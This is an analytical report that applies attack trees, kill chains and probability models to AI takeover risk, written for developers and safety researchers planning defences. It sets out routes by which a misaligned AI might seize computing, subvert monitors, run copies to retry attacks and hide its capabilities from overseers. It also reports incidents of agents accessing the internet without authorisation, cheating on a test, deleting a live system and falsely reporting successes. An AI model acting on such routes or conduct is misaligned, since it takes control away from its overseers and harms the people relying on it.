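Schneier described the method informally, and Mauw and Oostdijk (2005) gave it an exact meaning in *Foundations of Attack Trees*. They define an attack as a collection of leaves that together reach the goal, and a tree as a compact way to write a set of attacks. The example represents two attacks, {A, C} and {B, C}, which are the minimal cut sets of the fault tree without M. Two trees that represent the same set of attacks are equivalent, whatever their shape.

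Equivalent trees ought to give the same answer, and Mauw and Oostdijk work out when they will. The order and grouping of items under a gate must make no difference, and the rule for AND gates must distribute over the rule for OR gates, as multiplication does over addition. Costs meet this condition:

x + min(y, z) = min(x + y, x + z)

Some reasonable questions about an attack tree get different answers depending on how the analyst draws it. One is how much it would cost to defend against every attack in the tree. A defender can stop a single attack by blocking its cheapest leaf, and might estimate the cost of stopping several by adding up the cost of stopping each. Suppose it costs 5 to block A, 5 to block B and 8 to block C. If the analyst draws the tree as (A or B) and C, these rules give 8, the price of blocking C. If the analyst draws the same two attacks as (A and C) or (B and C), the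 rules give 10, the price of blocking A and B separately. The second figure is too high because blocking C once would stop both attacks. A developer therefore can't plan its defences by simply reversing the attacker's calculation.

### Choice and chance

Budde and colleagues show that basic fault trees and attack trees are mathematically identical as long as the analyst asks only which combinations of leaves reach the top. They differ once the analyst adds probabilities. In a fault tree, either input to an OR gate might happen by chance, so the gate's probability is the chance that at least one does. In an attack tree, the attacker chooses between the inputs, so analysts usually take the probability of the attacker's best option. In one of the paper's examples, the same gates and leaf probabilities give 0.455 as a fault tree and 0.35 as an attack tree.

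With the earlier probabilities of 0.02 for A and 0.05 for B, the OR gate gives 0.069 in the fault tree and 0.05 in the attack tree. Oddly, an attacker who can choose looks less dangerous than chance, because the attack tree allows only one attempt. Oliveira, Nicoletti and colleagues (*An ontological lens on attack trees*, 2025) observe that analysts take the maximum because they assume the attacker will pick the best option, and that the diagram does not record this assumption.

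The assumption that an attacker takes only one route is doubtful for an AI that can run many copies of itself, and OpenAI's models took both routes in July 2026. The fault-tree formula may be more accurate for an attacker that can try A and B together, unless a failed attempt on one route would alert the people guarding the other.

In the fault tree, a lower probability for M reduced the risk. The attack tree leaves M out because an attacker already has its goal. The figure of 75 therefore measures how hard the task would be for a system that was already trying to do it, not how likely such a system is. A developer that planned its safety work from the attack tree alone would see no benefit in training systems to have better goals.

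A misaligned system that took its best route would succeed with probability 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. An analyst can then put M back by multiplying by its earlier probability of 0.1, which gives 0.0025, the same figure as the fault tree gave for the cut set {M, B, C}.

The analyst also has to make an assumption about how many attackers there are. Oliveira and colleagues note that a tree with a single root implies either one attacker or several with the same goal, and that the notation can't show which. Adding up the work of the many agents in the July 2026 incident as the effort of one attack makes sense only if they had the same goal.

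### Countermeasures and replies

Schneier's trees contain only the attacker's moves. *Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and colleagues, 2012) added the defender's moves. Any node can have a countermeasure, any countermeasure can have an attack against it, and so on.

To find the attacker's lowest cost, they give every defensive action an infinite price, since the attacker cannot perform it. A countermeasure without a reply therefore closes its branch. If there is a reply, the attacker pays for that as well. In their worked example, an attack has two steps that cost 5 and 7, and the reply to the countermeasure costs 6:

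5 + 7 + min(∞, 6) = 18

The extra 30 units on route B could come from a safeguard that the developer adds to its own computing and the attacker can defeat for 30, which raises the cost of B from 55 to 85. If the attacker could not defeat the safeguard, B would be closed, but the cheapest attack would still cost only 90, through A. A perfect safeguard on B would therefore raise the cost of the cheapest attack no more than one that costs 35 to defeat.

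Countermeasures can also create new routes. Kordy and colleagues describe how computer systems began to require strong passwords to prevent guessing, so people wrote them on notes or reused them across accounts. In the same tree, a company hires a guard and gives the guard keys to every room, which an intruder can then steal. An AI company that set up a monitor with access to all its agents' work might face a similar problem, because the monitor would be worth subverting. Subverting it would be a new branch under an OR gate, and that branch could be cheaper than any existing attack.

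An attack-defence tree shows how each side can respond to the other, but not what each side knows when it moves or how it would choose among its responses. Game theory addresses both questions.

### What an AI would pay with

*Quantitative Questions on Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer, 2012) treats the question of what an attack costs as underspecified until the analyst says whose costs are meant and whether to take the minimum, maximum or average. Besides money, analysts have measured cost by time, skill, the chance of detection and the penalty for getting caught.

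Estimating an attack's cost in money suits some attackers better than others. The estimates in O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, a passage on attack trees in a handbook about securing servers, assume that the attacker hires other people to do the work. For an attacker with the skills to do it alone, the handbook recommends estimating time instead. A misaligned AI would be closer to the second case, since it might have no money and could run on computing that someone else was paying for.

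Each measure needs its own rule at an AND gate, and running more copies affects each one differently:

| Measure | Rule at an AND gate | Effect of running more copies |
|---|---|---|
| Money or computing | Add | Uses more |
| Time | Add for steps in sequence, take the longest for steps in parallel | Shortens work that copies can share |
| Skill | Take the highest level required | Little, unless copies can pool what they find |
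| Risk of exposure | Combine as probabilities | Usually raises it |

An attack can take less time when copies of the attacker work in parallel. In an example from Budde and colleagues, a burglar has to switch off an alarm and silence a dog. One burglar needs the sum of the two times, while two burglars need only the longer one. An AI with spare computing could often divide its work among copies in the same way. But it could not start to outlast people's response until it had taken something for them to respond to, so the time for C would still be added to the time for A or B.

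For skill, Mauw and Oostdijk take the highest level at an AND gate and the lowest at an OR gate, which meets their condition. If A requires skill level 7, B level 5 and C level 6, a system at level 6 can carry out the attack through B and C. Adding the levels for B and C would give 11 and wrongly suggest that this route was far out of reach.

The chances of discovery at each step can't simply be added. If two steps carry independent chances of discovery of 10 and 20 per cent, the chance that at least one exposes the attacker is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28 per cent. An analyst can still use addition by replacing each chance d with −ln(1 − d), because these values add exactly for independent steps. If a hundred copies each ran an independent 1 per cent risk, there would be a 63 per cent chance that someone discovered at least one of them. Discovering one copy might also end the whole attack, since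 people could then shut down the rest. Copies save time, but they may be a liability for an attacker that needs to stay hidden.

### Skills that the attacker pays for once

Addition also fails when one action serves several steps. *On quantitative analysis of attack–defense trees with repeated labels* (Kordy and Wideł, 2018) gives the example of a thief who wants to empty a bank account. The online route requires the victim's user name and password, and a single fake website, at a cost of 70, would collect both. The usual calculation up the tree counts the website twice, so it wrongly identifies robbing the victim through a cash machine as the cheapest attack, at 165. The online route actually costs 140. A defender who relied on the calculation would prepare for the wrong attack.

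Kordy and Wideł correct this by running the calculation twice for a reused action. In one run they rule the action out, and in the other they set its cost to zero and add the cost back once at the end. They keep the lower result. The number of runs can double with every reused action, so a tree with 20 reused actions could need about a million runs.

For an AI, a reused action would often be learning a skill. Suppose that A's 70 units and C's 20 each include 18 for learning the same skill, which B does not require. Counting the skill once, the attack through A costs 70 + 20 − 18 = 72, and A replaces B as the cheapest route. If the system already learned the skill in training, the cost of acquiring it is close to zero for that system and every copy of it. Kordy and Wideł leave open the harder case in which one action lowers the cost of another without replacing it, as when a powerful computer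 makes it quicker to guess a password.

These problems make a single total hard to defend. Analysts can instead keep the measures separate and discard only attacks that are worse than some other attack in at least one respect and better in none. Fila and Wideł (2019) developed a way to do this for cost, time, difficulty and probability together, including in trees with reused actions. If the attack through A cost more than the attack through B but carried less risk of exposure, both would stay on the list, and the analyst would not have to guess how much a misaligned AI cared about staying hidden.

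### Capability and access

Schneier insists that a tree is of little use without knowledge of the attacker. Bored graduate students will probably not resort to blackmail, while organised criminals can afford expensive attacks and may accept the risk of prison. For an AI, the two facts that matter most about a leaf are what the system must be able to do and what it must be able to reach. In general terms, the example would need something like this:

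| Leaf | Required capability | Required access |
|---|---|---|
| A: gain computing outside the developer | Compromise or obtain unfamiliar systems | A connection to outside networks |
| B: gain computing inside the developer | Operate the developer's systems unaided | Permissions on those systems |
| C: outlast people's response | Keep running while people try to stop it | Computing that the responders cannot find or switch off |

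A single number does not show this distinction. Suppose that 40 of the 55 units for B represent the effort of obtaining permissions. An agent that already has permissions like an employee's, as Pistillo and colleagues describe, would need only the other 15, and the lowest total for any attack would fall from 75 to 35 even though the system would be no more capable than before.

Access is often a condition that the attacker cannot obtain by spending more money or effort. Oliveira and colleagues criticize attack trees for mixing actions with conditions. In their example, a tree for stealing a PIN, one leaf is intercepting transactions and another is the bank using weak encryption. The attacker must spend resources on the first, while the second is either true or false. Labeling capability and access separately keeps the analyst from making up a resource estimate for something the developer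 decides.

The labels also make the tree easier to update. The analyst can check the capability column when a developer releases a more capable model, and the access column when a company gives its agents new permissions. The analyst then marks a leaf "impossible", in Schneier's sense, if the system lacks the capability or access it requires, and recalculates the root. The result is only as reliable as the capability tests, since a test that missed a skill would close a branch that was open.

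### Attack trees with an AI as the attacker

Published attack trees with a misaligned AI as the attacker appear to be rare. In the abstract of their review of AI risk modelling, Touzet and colleagues list tools that include fault trees and event trees but not attack trees, and their examples of adversaries are cyber criminals and terrorist organisations. Much of the work on attacks and AI agents treats the AI as the target. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), for example, sorts attacks on AI agents into eight classes, such as planting false information in an agent's memory.

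Some related work does start from a misaligned system. *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (2026), from Google DeepMind, includes a catalogue of tactics such a system might use, modelled on one that security teams use for human intruders. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) examines how a system deployed inside an AI company might sway employees' decisions, and proposes a framework for arguing that a developer has kept this risk low. In the example, manipulation could be one way to outlast people's response, so it would belong under C.

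Catalogues like Google DeepMind's could supply many of the leaves for an attack tree. Analysts would still have to set the tree's gates by working out which tactics are alternatives and which depend on one another. They would then have to estimate the resources each tactic would require of a system that nobody has yet observed attempting a takeover. The gates are probably easier to work out than these estimates, and would be useful even without them.

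## Kill chains and the stages of an attack

Unlike an attack tree, a kill chain describes a single route, with stages that must happen in sequence. Drawn as a tree, it would be a single AND gate with ordered leaves, so a defender who could reliably block any one stage would stop the whole attack.

### From finding a target to striking it

The US Air Force's targeting sequence has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000), it grew out of a 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, then the service's chief of staff. He predicted that early in the 21st century it would be possible to "find, fix or track, and target anything that moves", and the engage and assess steps came later.

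The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* defines each step. "Find" means detecting something that may be worth attacking, and "fix" means confirming what it is and exactly where. In the "track" step, sensors follow it continuously. In the "target" step, staff choose a weapon and the effect they want, check legal and other restrictions, and obtain approval. "Engage" means carrying out the attack, and "assess" means checking whether it worked.

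*It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) gives an example from the invasion of Iraq. At about 2 p.m. on 7 April 2003, someone reported seeing Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood. Commanders redirected a B-1 bomber at 2.48 p.m., and by 3 p.m. its bombs had left a large crater at the target. But Hussein survived, and US troops captured him that December. He had probably left or had never been there, in which case the strike failed at an early step even though the bombs landed where the crew intended.

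The Mitchell Institute (2023), a US air power think tank, stresses that a strike needs every step. If a radar loses contact with a moving target even briefly, the crew has to identify it again before continuing. Opponents have learned to attack the early steps. *Compressing the Kill Chain*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes how Serb forces in the 1999 Kosovo war hid their tanks under trees when they were not using them. China's armed forces plan to go further by jamming the data links and destroying the sensors that connect one step to the next.

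The Mitchell Institute's long-term answer is a "kill web", in which several sensors, aircraft and weapons can substitute for one another. This puts an OR gate under each step, so a chain is fragile only if the attacker lacks alternatives. If each of the six steps fails 10 per cent of the time, a simple chain succeeds with probability 0.9⁶, or 53 per cent. With two independent options for every step, each step fails only 1 per cent of the time, and the sequence succeeds 94 per cent of the time.

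The steps also do not always follow one another. Air Force doctrine describes targeting as iterative, with steps that sometimes run in parallel. For instance, an armed drone may find and fix a target almost at once.

### Seven stages of an intrusion

The planner of a military kill chain wants to complete it. In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011), Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the defence company Lockheed Martin used the idea to help defenders break an attacker's chain. They were concerned with well-funded intruders who spend years trying to steal secrets from the same organisations. They noted that analysts had already modelled roadside bombings in a similar way, from raising the money to carrying out the attack.

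Their intrusion kill chain has seven stages. They set these against a table of defensive actions, some of which appear here in simplified form:

| Stage | What the intruder does | Examples of defences |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Researches and selects a target | Analysis of visits to the organisation's website |
| Weaponization | Packages malicious software for delivery | Network monitoring |
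| Delivery | Sends the package to the target | Alert users, filters |
| Exploitation | Gets the software to run | Updates that remove the flaw it uses |
| Installation | Sets up lasting access | Antivirus software |
| Command and control | Opens a channel for directing the machine | Firewalls |
| Actions on objectives | Carries out the original aim, usually stealing data | Audit logs, decoy systems |

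The full table has a column for each of six actions from US military doctrine: detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive and destroy. At the exploitation stage, for example, monitoring software can detect the attack, and an update can deny it by removing the flaw. Many cells are empty, and no defence appears under "destroy". Hutchins and colleagues suggest using such gaps to decide where to invest.

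Hutchins and colleagues argue that persistent intruders have no inherent advantage over defenders, because intruders must pass every stage of an attack and the defender needs to stop them at only one. This contradicts the common claim that an attacker needs to succeed only once while a defender has to succeed every time. Lockheed Martin's *Cyber Kill Chain* page still describes the model as identifying what adversaries "must complete" to achieve their objective.

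They also argue that repeated attempts help the defender. In their example, an intruder attacks the same organisation in December, March and June. The defenders block the December attack at delivery, then study it and discover that it would have used a previously unknown software flaw. In March the intruder gets past the earlier defences by changing the packaging and delivery, but uses the same flaw, which the defenders now know about. By June they have defences at every stage from weaponization to command and control.

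This argument depends on intruders reusing their tools. Hutchins and colleagues say intruders have to do this because building everything afresh for each attempt would cost too much. The argument also depends on defenders reconstructing the whole attack, including the stages the intruder would have reached next. Blocking and deleting a suspicious email would stop one attack but reveal little about how to stop another.

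### What happens when the attacker tries again

Suppose that each of the seven stages stops the attacker 30 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The attacker passes all seven with probability

0.7⁷ ≈ 0.082

or about 8 per cent. None of these defences is impressive by itself, but together they stop 92 per cent of attempts. If the attacker makes 20 independent attempts, however, the probability that at least one succeeds is

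1 − (1 − 0.082)²⁰ ≈ 0.82

or about 82 per cent. The odds already favour the attacker after nine attempts. Whether the chain protects the defender therefore depends heavily on what follows a failure:

| What follows a failure | Attacker's overall chance of success |
|---|---|
| The campaign ends | 8% |
| The attacker starts again, up to 20 attempts in all, and the defender learns nothing | 82% |
| The same, but the first failure teaches the defender to stop 90% of later attempts at one stage | 27% |
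| The attacker can try each stage up to three times without starting again | 83% |

The 27 per cent figure supports Hutchins and colleagues, since learning to defend a single stage well removes most of the benefit of trying again. But this result depends on the attacker using the same method at that stage each time. In the last row, where the attacker keeps its progress, three tries at each stage are worth about as much as 20 attempts from the beginning, so it matters whether the defender removes an intruder completely or only blocks its latest move.

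A foreign spy whose attack fails can usually try again from home, but a misaligned AI may have more to lose, because the developer could shut it down or retrain it after one failed attempt. That would make the 8 per cent figure the relevant one, if someone noticed the attempt and understood it. OpenAI's staff, for instance, noticed unauthorised internet access in May 2026 but did not prevent the July attack on Hugging Face. An early warning reduces the attacker's odds of success only if it leads to a change in the defences.

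An AI could also make many attempts at once by running copies of itself. If it made twenty attempts simultaneously, the defender could not learn from the first before the others began. And if AI made new tools easy to write, intruders would have less reason to reuse old ones, which would weaken the economic argument that Hutchins and colleagues rely on. But copies of one system probably share its blind spots. If they tended to fail for the same reasons, twenty attempts would be only slightly more likely to succeed than one.

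Retries raise the probability of some steps in a takeover scenario but not others. In the four-leaf example, leaf B, in which a system gains control of computing inside the developer, had a probability of 0.05. If failures had no consequences and attempts were independent, 20 attempts would raise this to 0.64. Leaf M, the system's pursuit of a goal its developers reject, would stay at 0.1, because trying again does not change the goal. If leaf C, people's failure to reverse the seizure in time, also stayed at 0.5, the probability of the route through B would rise from 0.0025 to 0.032, a nearly thirteenfold increase. An analyst who estimates the chance of success from a single attempt may therefore underestimate it by an order of magnitude, even if the probability given for each leaf is correct.

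### Insiders and loops

Security specialists have criticised the intrusion kill chain mainly because it describes an outsider breaking in. Malone's *Using an Expanded Cyber Kill Chain Model to Increase Attack Resiliency* (2016) quotes Patrick Reidy, who had spoken about insider threats at the FBI, as saying that the model is excellent for external attacks but "doesn't exactly work for insider threats". An employee who decides to steal data already has an account and knows where the data is. According to Dark Reading's *Reactive or Proactive?*, organisations that tried to fit insiders into the chain had to skip stages.

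Engel (2014), in *Deconstructing The Cyber Kill Chain*, objects that the chain also covers too little of what an outsider does after getting in. An intruder may spend months exploring the network between establishing a channel into it and achieving the final aim, and Engel argues that targeted attackers thrive in this period. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fixating on the Kill Chain Model is Misleading* similarly criticises strategies that concentrate on keeping every intruder out. The criticism is slightly unfair to Hutchins and colleagues, whose last three stages take place inside the victim's systems and have defences in the table, but their chain does put almost everything that matters once an intruder is inside into the seventh stage.

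Malone's solution was to add two more chains. The original ends with a breach of the network's outer defences. The second covers movement through the network to the target system, and the third covers learning how that system works and manipulating it. Malone also sketched the attack as a spiral and as a tree, since an intruder who reaches a new machine may have to start exploring again from there. Tech Monitor reported that the security company Carbon Black later proposed replacing the chain with a loop. Carbon Black sells security products, so it also has a commercial reason to promote a new model.

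Malone estimated that, of the added stages, studying the target system and preparing software for it each take between a week and three months, gaining access takes about an hour, and the final action takes about a second. The defender succeeds if detecting and removing the intruder takes less time than the attacker needs for the whole sequence. Most of the attacker's time goes on reading documentation and writing software, which AI agents can do quickly. If an AI cut the study and preparation stages from months to days, a defender who used to respond fast enough might be far too slow.

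The choice of stages also affects what defenders notice. Muller (2024) did fieldwork in security organisations between 2018 and 2023, and argues in *Cybersecurity in practice* that analysts take their categories of threat from the kill chain in advance, which shapes what they recognise as dangerous. An analyst who expects every attack to start with a break-in may see nothing wrong when an authorised user, or an AI agent with similar permissions, misuses ordinary access.

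### ATT&CK and the Diamond Model

Many analysts now use MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of intruders' behaviour that the US research organisation MITRE compiles from observed attacks. Its main headings are tactics, an intruder's immediate purposes, such as gaining initial access or moving to another machine. Each tactic includes techniques, the methods that serve that purpose, and procedures, the specific ways intruders have used those methods. The catalogue at first concentrated on what intruders do after getting in, but it now also covers their preparations.

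ATT&CK's tactics have no required order, and Rapid7 (2021), a security company, describes the framework as "time-agnostic". An analyst can record an insider who uses only three tactics, or an intruder who returns to the same one five times, without treating either as an exception. But without an order, ATT&CK cannot show which move has to come before another or how much time remains to stop the attack. A later model, the Unified Kill Chain, is meant to restore the sequence.

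ATT&CK can still supply the steps for a probability estimate. Jackson and colleagues describe a set of risk models that use its categories to divide AI-assisted cyberattacks into steps. The models estimate how much AI changes the attacker's chance of passing each step, the number of attackers, and how often each attacker tries. The last two estimates matter as much as the steps, as the retry calculation shows.

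The Diamond Model describes an incident by four linked features instead of stages: the adversary, its capability, the infrastructure it uses and the victim. Analysts can start with whichever feature they know and work towards the others. In the attack on Hugging Face, the victim was obvious, and investigators could examine the machines that the agents ran on and what the agents had managed to do. The adversary is the hardest feature to identify, because it is unclear whether the cooperating agents were one adversary or many.

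### How well the models fit a misaligned AI

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, June 2026) compares the three frameworks as tools for detecting AI systems outside human control. It draws on a literature review and interviews with 14 experts in fields including cybersecurity, digital investigations and AI safety. In one of its two scenarios, an agent escapes from where it was running and gathers resources for itself. In the other, an agent that an organisation deployed legitimately goes beyond what the organisation intended.

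They judge the kill chain the least transferable of the three because it assumes a logical sequence that an AI's behaviour may not follow. One interviewee, who investigates human rights abuses, shared this doubt, suggesting that an AI's behaviour might be "scattered". Another expert thought the first rogue systems might act strangely instead of efficiently, perhaps by replaying patterns from their training data. The expert mentioned an AI that had tried to submit fabricated research to an open-source software project, which no rational human attacker would do.

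The kill chain also requires analysts to infer what an attacker is trying to do, since the same action may be reconnaissance for one aim and the final step for another. This is harder if analysts cannot read the attacker's goal. Bollinger and colleagues therefore prefer the Diamond Model's emphasis on infrastructure and capability, which people can observe. They value ATT&CK for organising behaviour but say its techniques are too specific to human intruders.

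A table in their study matches eight kinds of worrying AI behaviour to the frameworks that might help detect them. ATT&CK and the Diamond Model each appear five times. The kill chain appears once, for a system that gradually departs from its authorised limits, and the table marks its applicability there as limited.

ATT&CK has the same problem with insiders. An agent that an organisation has deployed already has access to its tools, so it can skip the catalogue's categories for reconnaissance, gathering resources and getting in. Bollinger and colleagues cite a coding agent at Amazon Web Services that received a routine task in December 2025 and decided that the most efficient solution was to delete and rebuild a live system, which caused a 13-hour outage. The agent did not need to break in, so there was no earlier stage at which a defender could have caught it. The incident was nothing like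 a takeover, but it shows how much harm one authorised action can do.

The ranking is the judgement of Bollinger and colleagues, not a vote among the 14 experts or a test on real cases. They also judged the frameworks as means of detection. A sequence that doesn't help anyone recognise an attack from scattered traces could still help a developer plan safeguards. For instance, an AI has to gain computing power before it can keep that power from people, whatever its goal and however erratic its behaviour. A developer can plan around that dependency without assuming that the AI will follow a recognisable campaign.

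Some interviewees doubted that any framework for human attackers would be much help. One experienced investigator called the analogy "more restrictive than helpful" and compared a rogue AI to an alien invasion. Even when investigators discover a new group of Russian-backed hackers, they can draw on decades of research into what such groups want and how they work. They would have no such research on a rogue AI.

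Bollinger and colleagues think this applies mainly to an agent that has escaped. When a system is deployed inside an institution, investigators can find out its task, its access, the pressures on the institution and who was supposed to check the system's decisions. If a bank's trading system began to exceed its limits, investigators could use its permissions and instructions to narrow down what it could have done and decide where to look. They already use this kind of information to study human insiders. It may often be enough to identify which safeguards a misaligned system would have to get past, though it does not reveal what the system wants.

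### When people set the goal

Kill-chain stages describe an AI's behaviour much better when people have planned the attack. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it identified as Chinese and state-sponsored had used the company's Claude Code tool in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. A few of the intrusions succeeded.

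Anthropic described the campaign in phases, from choosing targets and studying their systems to collecting data and documenting the results. Human operators chose the targets and approved the main transitions, such as moving from studying a system to attacking it. According to Anthropic, they had to step in at perhaps four to six points in each intrusion. They also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes reported successes that had not happened.

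The campaign suggests that a kill chain can still be useful when an AI does most of the work. The sequence was clear because people had chosen an aim and organised the work around it. They also gave the approvals that separated one phase from the next. A misaligned system might also plan in stages, but it would not need to stop for approval, and observers might not know which aim the stages served.

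The July 2026 incident falls somewhere between these cases, because people set the test but the agents chose to cheat on it. An analyst can sort the events into stages with hindsight, but someone who had seen only the unauthorised internet access in May would have found it much harder to say what stage it belonged to, or whether it was part of an attack.

### A catalogue for loss of control

In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported that there was no equivalent of ATT&CK for loss of control. This makes risk models harder to compare, because two research groups may divide the same scenario into different steps and give them different names. With a shared catalogue, the groups could at least tell whether they disagreed about the probability of a step or one of them had left it out.

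Google DeepMind's roadmap, published in July 2026, contains a draft catalogue of tactics that AI systems might use, and a 2026 forum post contains another. Neither can yet be based on real intrusions, as ATT&CK is. Experiments can show that a system can carry out a tactic, but not how often systems would use it outside the laboratory or what they would do next.

Bollinger and colleagues want a catalogue for AI to be built from documented cases. They also think it needs a new tactic, "capability concealment", in which a system gives its overseers plausible explanations while hiding the full extent of its activities. ATT&CK covers hiding from security tools but has no category for misleading a system's overseers.

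The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, has documented hundreds of incidents by collecting conversations in which users reported deception or other worrying behaviour by AI systems. These incidents could supply examples of individual tactics for a kill chain, but they would be less help with the later stages of a takeover, which nobody has observed, or with the order in which a misaligned system would combine its tactics.

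## When the steps depend on each other

Most of the calculations so far have treated the steps of a scenario as independent, so the chance that all of them happen is the product of their separate chances. The calculation for the seven-stage intrusion, for example, assumed that an attacker who got past one defence was no more likely to get past the next. That assumption is hard to accept for a takeover, because the same AI system would be attempting most of the steps.

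### Ten steps and one hidden factor

Suppose a scenario has ten steps, each with a probability of 0.5. If they are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is

0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001

or about 0.1 per cent. Now suppose that every step depends on the system's general capability, which is equally likely to be high or low. A system with high capability passes each step with probability 0.95, and one with low capability passes with probability 0.05. Each step still has an overall probability of 0.5, but the chance that all ten succeed becomes

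0.5 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.05¹⁰ ≈ 0.30

The scenario is now about 300 times as likely, although the probability of each step is unchanged. An expert who considered the steps one at a time would give the same ten answers in both cases. Those answers are consistent with any probability for the whole scenario from 0 to 50 per cent. It cannot be higher because a combination of events is never more likely than the least likely event in it.

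Because of this ceiling, ignoring dependence could cause a much larger error in the ten-step scenario than in the four-leaf example. The cut set {M, B, C] in the four-leaf example had a probability of 0.0025. However closely the leaves were related, that probability could not exceed 0.05, the probability of B, so the figure could be at most 20 times too low. In the ten-step scenario, ignoring dependence could make the total about 500 times too low.

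An OR gate reverses the effect. If the ten steps were independent alternative routes to the same goal, the chance that at least one worked would be 99.9 per cent. With the hidden factor, the chance is only 70 per cent, because a system with low capability would probably fail at all of them. An analyst who assumes independence may therefore underestimate the risk at AND gates and overestimate it at OR gates in the same tree.

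### Common causes in reliability engineering

Engineers have long dealt with common-cause failure, in which one event disables several parts at once. Two reactor pumps that each fail once in a thousand attempts would both fail only once in a million if their failures were independent, but a flood, a power cut or a maintenance error could stop both.

The beta-factor model, which the engineer Karl Fleming introduced in the 1970s, allows for this with one extra number. Beta (β) is the share of each pump's failures that come from a cause affecting all the pumps. If one pump fails with probability Q, the chance that both fail is

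P(both fail) = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

With Q = 0.001 and β = 0.1, this comes to about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the figure for independent pumps. A third identical pump would hardly reduce this probability, because whatever stopped the first two would usually stop the third. A different kind of pump, such as one driven by steam instead of electricity, would help more.

AI safeguards can share causes of failure in the same way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a failure-mode analysis, warns that shared infrastructure or shared assumptions can make several safeguards fail together. Suppose a developer uses two AI monitors, each of which misses 5 per cent of harmful actions. If their failures were independent, both would miss 0.25 per cent of those actions. If the developer built them from the same underlying model and β were 0.3, both would miss about 1.6 per cent, more than six times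 as many.

The 0.3 is invented. Nuclear engineers can estimate β from records of past failures, but developers have no comparable record for monitors facing a system that is trying to evade them. The beta-factor model also treats a common cause as something that either happens or doesn't, but an AI's capability is a matter of degree.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a widely discussed multi-step estimate of takeover risk in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). It concerns AI systems that are highly capable, can make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would help them. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

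| Premise, by 2070 | Probability given the earlier premises |
|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still seem attractive to deploy | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
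| 5. This grows until AI permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The six figures multiply to about 5 per cent. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. Raising the third and fifth figures from 40 to 57 per cent would be enough to produce that increase, without a dramatic change of mind about any one premise.

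The condition attached to each figure makes a large difference. Carlsmith's 40 per cent for the fifth premise is the chance of disempowerment once AI systems have done a trillion dollars of damage. Without assuming any of the premises, the chance of disempowerment by this route is only 5.4 per cent. Entering 5.4 per cent in the fifth row by mistake would give a total of 0.7 per cent.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

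Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for arguing that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, thinks people often make this kind of mistake, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. They divide an event into many stages, give each a moderate probability and multiply the probabilities until the event looks very unlikely. For example, in August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive and gave him a 50 per cent chance at each. But a candidate who survived the first few would probably be more popular than Silver had assumed, and therefore likely to survive the rest.

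Yudkowsky identifies three errors: people don't revise their view of the later stages enough when they imagine the earlier ones succeeding, they are reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 1, and they overlook other routes to the same outcome. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), raised similar concerns in a review of Carlsmith's report. He argued that there are many ways for AI to end in disaster and that a list of requirements obscures this.

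The book prompted the same dispute. A critical review, *against if anyone builds it everyone dies*, points out that even if each of five stages has a 90 per cent chance of going wrong, the chance that all five go wrong is only 59 per cent (0.9⁵). A reader objected that the errors in those estimates are probably correlated, so the reviewer should not multiply the estimates as if they were independent.

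Whether the objection succeeds depends on what the 90 per cent figures mean. If each is the probability of a stage succeeding given that the earlier stages succeeded, multiplying them is correct however strongly the stages depend on one another, because the product rule holds for all events. In the ten-step example, the conditional probabilities are 0.5 for the first step, 0.905 for the second and about 0.95 for each of the others. The second is much higher than the first because passing the first step raises the chance that the system has high capability from 50 to 95 per cent. Multiplying these probabilities gives the correct answer of 30 per cent.

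The reader's objection does apply to someone who repeats the same figure without learning from the earlier stages. Suppose the true figure is equally likely to be 80 per cent at every stage or 100 per cent at every stage. The average is 90 per cent, but the chance that things go wrong at all five stages is (0.8⁵ + 1) / 2, or 66 per cent. An estimator who learned from each stage would start at 90 per cent and reach 94 per cent by the fifth.

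Properly conditional probabilities therefore avoid the first of Yudkowsky's errors, but they are hard to produce. To estimate Carlsmith's fifth premise, a person has to imagine a world in which AI systems have already done enormous damage. Such systems would probably be very capable, which makes disempowerment more likely, but people would also be alarmed and might already be fighting back, which makes it less likely. An estimate that considers only one of these effects is not properly conditional and could be too high or too low.

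A low total may still be right despite the charge of fallacy, since many stories with a long list of requirements are improbable. An analyst can check the total by estimating fewer, larger steps. Carlsmith's third, fourth and fifth figures, for example, multiply to about 10 per cent. Someone who accepts all three but directly estimates the chance of the whole sequence at 50 per cent has contradicted themselves and needs to reconsider one answer or the other. This check doesn't find routes that the analyst never thought of.

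### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, ask what would have to happen for humanity to survive. They describe four barriers, any one of which would be enough:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
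- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable systems that have the goal of destroying humanity.

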